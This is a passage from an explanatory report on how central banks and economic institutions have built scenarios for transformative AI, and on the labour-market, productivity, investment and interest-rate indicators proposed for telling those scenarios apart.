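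The financial risks could come before the benefits. Households that lost their wages might default on their loans, and new technology could make expensive data centres obsolete before their owners had repaid the debt. Barhoumi and colleagues suggested that central banks consider whether to extend emergency lending to important financial firms that are not banks, with safeguards against reckless risk-taking. The presentations had also raised the risk that investors expecting explosive growth could push up real interest rates before the growth happened, making government debt more expensive. So far, there was little sign in interest rates that investors expected such growth.

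These findings are the judgements of about 45 people over a single day and include no estimates of how far wages or tax receipts would fall. The exercise also did not test slow technical progress, so it could not show which policies would be wasteful if AI progress stalled. Its most useful results are probably the measures that participants favoured in both scenarios, because those do not depend on how quickly AI spreads.

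### Officials who still compared AI with electricity

Sixteen days before the IMF workshop opened, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described a much more familiar kind of change in *The transformative power of AI* (2025). She recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and considered how long AI's lasting benefits would take to appear. She called AI a likely general-purpose technology that would raise productivity faster than electricity or personal computers had, according to *Lagarde*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. But she worried about slow adoption. Europe had already missed the chance to be a first mover and risked missing the wave of adoption too, she said in remarks quoted in The Irish Times' *EU missing the boat on AI, Lagarde warns* (2025).

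The ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, went a little further in March 2026. In *AI and the euro area economy* (2026), he still compared AI with electricity and the internet, but said that AI agents might increasingly act as independent economic agents and that AI could speed up innovation itself. His estimate of the productivity gain was nevertheless moderate. Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) put it at more than 4 percentage points over a decade, or about 0.4 points a year if that is the total gain.

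Some officials considered extreme outcomes from AI but set them aside. In June 2025 *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charted American output per person up to 2050. The chart included two hypothetical extremes, one in which machines that surpass human intelligence end scarcity and one in which humans go extinct. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving either much weight. They thought it more reasonable to expect an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade, which would make output per person about 3 percent higher. The press later paid a good deal of attention to the extinction scenario, but the note represented only the two researchers' views.

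In May 2026 Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, also said that she saw no evidence that AI would cause mass unemployment (investingLive, *I don't see mass unemployment or displacement from AI*, 2026). Barr had read the early data in much the same way, so the disagreement was less about current evidence than about how far to extrapolate from it. A stable labour market in 2026 is only weak evidence against the AGI scenarios, because employment figures reflect the AI that firms have already adopted and the scenarios involve systems that can do far more.

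### What prompted the scenarios

Korinek and the G7 panel named Hinton's prediction as a reason for including AGI, and the panel also cited Aschenbrenner. Barr pointed to AI agents and advances in open-source models. Barhoumi and colleagues reported that forecast timelines for AGI had shortened, and that parts of the technology industry now considered 8 to 10 years conservative. These stated reasons are mostly opinions about the future, some from people who run AI companies. They know the technology well, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

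Other explanations are inferences. ChatGPT's launch probably made officials more willing to listen. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model a month before Barr's first speech on scenarios. That may be why he mentioned open-source AI, though he did not name the company in the body of the speech.

Korinek's own influence is easier to document. He wrote the magazine article, sat on the G7 panel and co-organised the IMF workshop, and Barr cited his work. Because several institutions repeatedly drew on his work, the similarity between the exercises is weak evidence that they reached the same conclusion independently.

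### Official advice by December 2026

The US government made the strongest formal commitment to scenario planning, though it was not specifically about AGI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor that would conduct "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels" (quoted by Hujber for the nonprofit SSTI). The department confirmed the proposal in a news release. Its later web page, *AI Workforce Hub*, describes a research centre with 41 founding partners that will combine public and private data on jobs and skills, but does not mention scenarios.

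Barhoumi and colleagues gave more detailed advice in the IMF staff note of April 2026. They recommended that financial supervisors test banks against a fall in the value of AI companies, suggested that fiscal economists study a lasting decline in the labour share, and wanted the IMF to update its scenarios regularly as AI advanced.

By December 2026, it had become fairly common for economic institutions' staff, invited experts and individual officials to recommend using scenarios. But the G7 report, Barr's speeches and the IMF note did not commit any finance ministry or central bank to particular measures if AGI arrived.

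## Indicators proposed to tell the scenarios apart

In his December 2023 article, Korinek listed four groups of indicators that could help show which scenario is happening: tests of how well AI performs a wide range of work tasks; investment in AI research, talent and computer chips; adoption across the economy; and trends in productivity and the labour market. He considered the tests the most direct measure. He also wanted teams of experts to keep revising the probability of each scenario.

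In the IMF staff note of April 2026, Barhoumi and colleagues focused on what governments could not yet measure, and wanted near-real-time figures for each country on AI investment, prices, adoption and usage, and on the jobs and tasks that AI affects. They had assumed rapid technical progress in their exercise, so the open question was how fast AI would spread. Neither they nor Korinek gave numerical thresholds, such as a rate of productivity growth that would count as evidence for AGI.

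The predictions below are rough inferences from the scenarios. The last row comes from the IMF workshop's discussion of financial markets.

| Indicator | AI with modest effects | Transformative AI, slow diffusion | Transformative AI, runaway diffusion | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on work tasks | Levels off below skilled staff | Matches experts within five years | Matches experts within five years | Within months of a technical advance |
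| Investment | Boom, then disappointment | High, with setbacks | High and rising | Years before the benefits |
| Adoption | Wide but shallow | Deep in a few sectors | Deep almost everywhere | Months to years after the technology |
| Output per hour | Slightly faster growth | Slightly faster growth at first | Much faster growth | Often years after adoption |
| Jobs and labour share | Little overall change | Young workers lose out first | Broad job losses, falling labour share | Hiring first, totals later |
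| Long-term real interest rates | Little change | Higher, if investors expect faster growth | Much higher, if investors expect it | Possibly before any growth |

### AI performance on work tasks

Exam-style tests have become a poor indicator because leading models already match or beat people on many of them. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a different measure, which Barr cited in his February 2026 speech. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

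By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the pace METR found, models would progress from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month in about two and a half years. A long pause in the growth of task length would count against the scenarios with AGI in five years. Continued growth would be weaker evidence for those scenarios, since a system that fails half the time on software problems cannot yet replace an engineer and is even further from replacing a nurse.

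### Investment and adoption

Investment shows what companies expect AI to earn. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing director Georgieva (2026) expected this investment to exceed the sums that went into railways, the electricity grid and the internet. She also noted that the largest data-centre companies' share of investment-grade bond issuance had risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years.

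Spending on this scale fits both the AGI scenarios and the bust that Barr described. Barr pointed out that firms have historically spread the cost of computer chips over three years in their accounts, but some now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more. He saw this as a warning sign that firms may be adopting AI more slowly than the industry is building data centres.

Adoption figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. In December 2025, 17 percent of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey reported using AI, and the share was about 30 percent among those with more than 250 employees. The figure was 88 percent in a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, but that included any firm that had used AI in at least one part of the business, and most of those were still experimenting or running pilots. Barr also mentioned evidence that some employees use AI without telling their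 managers, which a survey of businesses would miss.

Counting the firms that use AI doesn't show whether a company uses a chatbot to draft emails or has replaced its claims department, so the IMF economists asked for data on usage as well as adoption. They also wanted data on prices, which are easier to follow. Barhoumi and colleagues reported that the cost of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent, so the price of access is probably no longer the main obstacle for many firms. Workshop participants put more weight on uncertain regulation, compliance costs, slow-moving organisations and lack of trust.

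### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known early sign of AI in the labour market comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and since updated. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed group of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

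Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers for every 100 in 2022, rather than 110). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The 13 and 16 percent declines in earlier versions are not comparable, because they came from a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

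Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

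This is roughly what the IMF's slow-diffusion scenario would look like in its early stages, with incumbents protected and new entrants shut out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth, but the gap falls to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees. That could mean something other than AI has hurt graduates, or that AI affects graduates most. The pattern is also stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released.

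The main objection came from Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, a company with an interest in the answer. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they argued that higher interest rates were the cause. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for large companies and when few firms could have reorganised around AI.

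They also showed how a general hiring freeze can look as though employers are singling out young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers stop hiring for a year but lay nobody off, it will have no 22-year-olds at the end of that year. The group aged 22 to 25 will have shrunk by a quarter, while each older group will be the same size because as many people age into it as age out.

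Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates did not explain well why entry-level hiring had fallen so disproportionately. By August they had a stronger answer, because the gap had kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also left the gap almost unchanged. The Google economists are probably right about much of the early decline, since its timing is so hard to explain by AI. Their explanation works less well for the widening since 2025.

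Other studies find a similar pattern among young workers but little sign of it in total employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose later figures run to the first half of 2026, reports that the number of American workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent over three years in the occupations where exposure to AI had grown most and rose by about 3 percent where it had grown least. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

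Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, with earlier summers and found no spike. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not significantly change the trend. This does not contradict the payroll study, because young people who cannot find work in an exposed occupation may take a job in another one.

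The same distinction applies to Georgieva's statement in October 2026 that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". That is a fair description of total employment, but she also cited IMF research showing that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10 percent. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to Fortune (2025) about a study of the whole US labour market, saying it could detect whether the house was on fire but not a stove fire in the kitchen.

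### Telling AI's effects from a recession

Central banks have to act before economists settle such arguments. Lower interest rates can bring back jobs lost in a recession, but not jobs that AI has permanently replaced. Barr warned in February 2026 that policymakers could find it difficult to distinguish these two kinds of job loss in real time, and that both could happen at once in different parts of the labour market. The dispute over the payroll study supports his warning, because four years after hiring began to fall, economists with millions of records still disagree about how much of the fall was due to interest rates.

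Output would help to distinguish an ordinary recession from Barr's "jobless boom". In a recession firms sell less and employ fewer people, whereas in a jobless boom output grows quickly while employment falls. A few quarters of growth without new jobs would not be enough to identify a jobless boom, because output often recovers before hiring does after a normal recession.

### The labour share and productivity

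If machines replace workers throughout the economy, the labour share should fall. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 52.9 percent of the value of output in the US nonfarm business sector in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share in a series that begins in 1947. This fits the AGI scenarios, but the labour share had already fallen in several countries long before generative AI, so the speed of the fall is more informative than the record low. In Britain the share fell by 5.5 percentage points over 34 years, and a similar fall within three or four years would be hard to explain as a continuation of the old trend.

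Productivity figures are even easier to misread. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew by 3.6 percent that quarter. This is an annualised rate. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in three months, a pace that would produce 3.6 percent growth if it continued for a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent.

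These figures show no sign of a takeoff, but they cannot rule out a moderate effect from AI. Georgieva thought AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in quarterly figures that swing by more than a point. Barr said productivity growth had been high for about five years, initially because firms had bought labour-saving equipment when workers were scarce and many new businesses had opened. Both developments began before firms used much generative AI. He also noted that as the effects of older innovations fade, the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual rate. AI could therefore be contributing to growth even if growth looks no faster than before.

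Gains may also arrive well after adoption. Barr cited research on manufacturers whose productivity followed a J-shaped curve, which fell while they paid the costs of adjusting to new technology and later rose above its old level. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, used the slow gains from electricity to explain why AI's effects were still much less visible in national statistics than in everyday use. But Nagel (2026), in *Already here, not yet everywhere*, also thought that AI could be spreading significantly faster than earlier technologies. If so, a long delay will become a less convincing explanation with each year of ordinary growth.

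### What interest rates say about expectations

Interest rates could respond before any of this, because they reflect what investors expect. Economists often approximate the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, as follows:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor in some years and rich in others. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and would rather borrow against their future income, so lenders can charge higher interest.

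With impatience of 1 percent and an aversion of 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives a rate of 11 percent. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2 to 10 percent in five years, a ten-year bond would yield about 7 percent, the average of five years at each rate. If they expected the jump in 20 years, the ten-year bond would still yield 3 percent, but a 30-year bond would yield about 5.7 percent. In principle, bond markets could therefore show whether investors expect AGI and roughly when.

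Barhoumi and colleagues saw little sign of such expectations in current rates, which is evidence against the idea that most investors are confident of AGI within a few years. It is weaker evidence about whether they consider it possible. An investor who gave the five-year case a 10 percent chance would want less than half a percentage point of extra yield on the ten-year bond, and ordinary news about government borrowing could hide a difference that small.

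Markets could also be wrong. Many bond investors may never have thought seriously about AGI, and those who have may not be able to move prices. A fund that bets on higher rates can lose money for years before it turns out to be right, and its clients may leave before then. The winnings would also be worth less if everyone was already rich when they arrived. The formula also treats everyone as one average person. Workers who expected AI to destroy their wages would save more, which would push rates down even if they expected the economy as a whole to boom.

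A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. Hopes of rapid growth would raise rates, but so could fear of being killed by AI, which would give people less reason to save. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise them. Barr had already modestly raised his estimate of the long-run neutral rate because of higher productivity, without forecasting anything like AGI.

### Slow diffusion or a modest technology

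Rapid progress in AI alongside ordinary productivity growth has two possible explanations. AI may be capable of transforming the economy but held back by licensing rules, old software and managers who do not trust it. Or it may do well in tests but add only a little to what firms produce. National statistics could look the same for years in either case, but a government would want to prepare for large job losses in the first and might waste money doing so in the second.

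The clearest evidence would come from firms that have already reorganised around AI. If slow diffusion is the explanation, models should eventually match skilled staff on whole projects, and these firms should produce much more per worker than similar firms that have not reorganised. Their lead should grow as the models improve, especially in work with few legal barriers, such as software. If the technology is the limit, models' performance on real work should level off, and even the most committed firms should see only small gains several years after adopting AI.

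Few existing studies measure this. The French comparison covers employment, but a firm could keep all its staff and produce twice as much. Firms that adopt AI early may also be better managed to begin with, a problem Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention. Economists would need to follow the same firms before and after adoption, with data on how they use AI and not just whether they have it.

Participants at the IMF workshop also discussed an intermediate case. AI could be extremely good at the tasks it does, and firms could adopt it widely, but total output might still grow slowly because other tasks hold production back. If AI designed a building in an afternoon, builders would still need a year to put it up. Architects' output per hour would rise sharply, while the construction industry's would barely change. Wages would help identify this case, because builders' pay should rise as their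 work becomes the main constraint.
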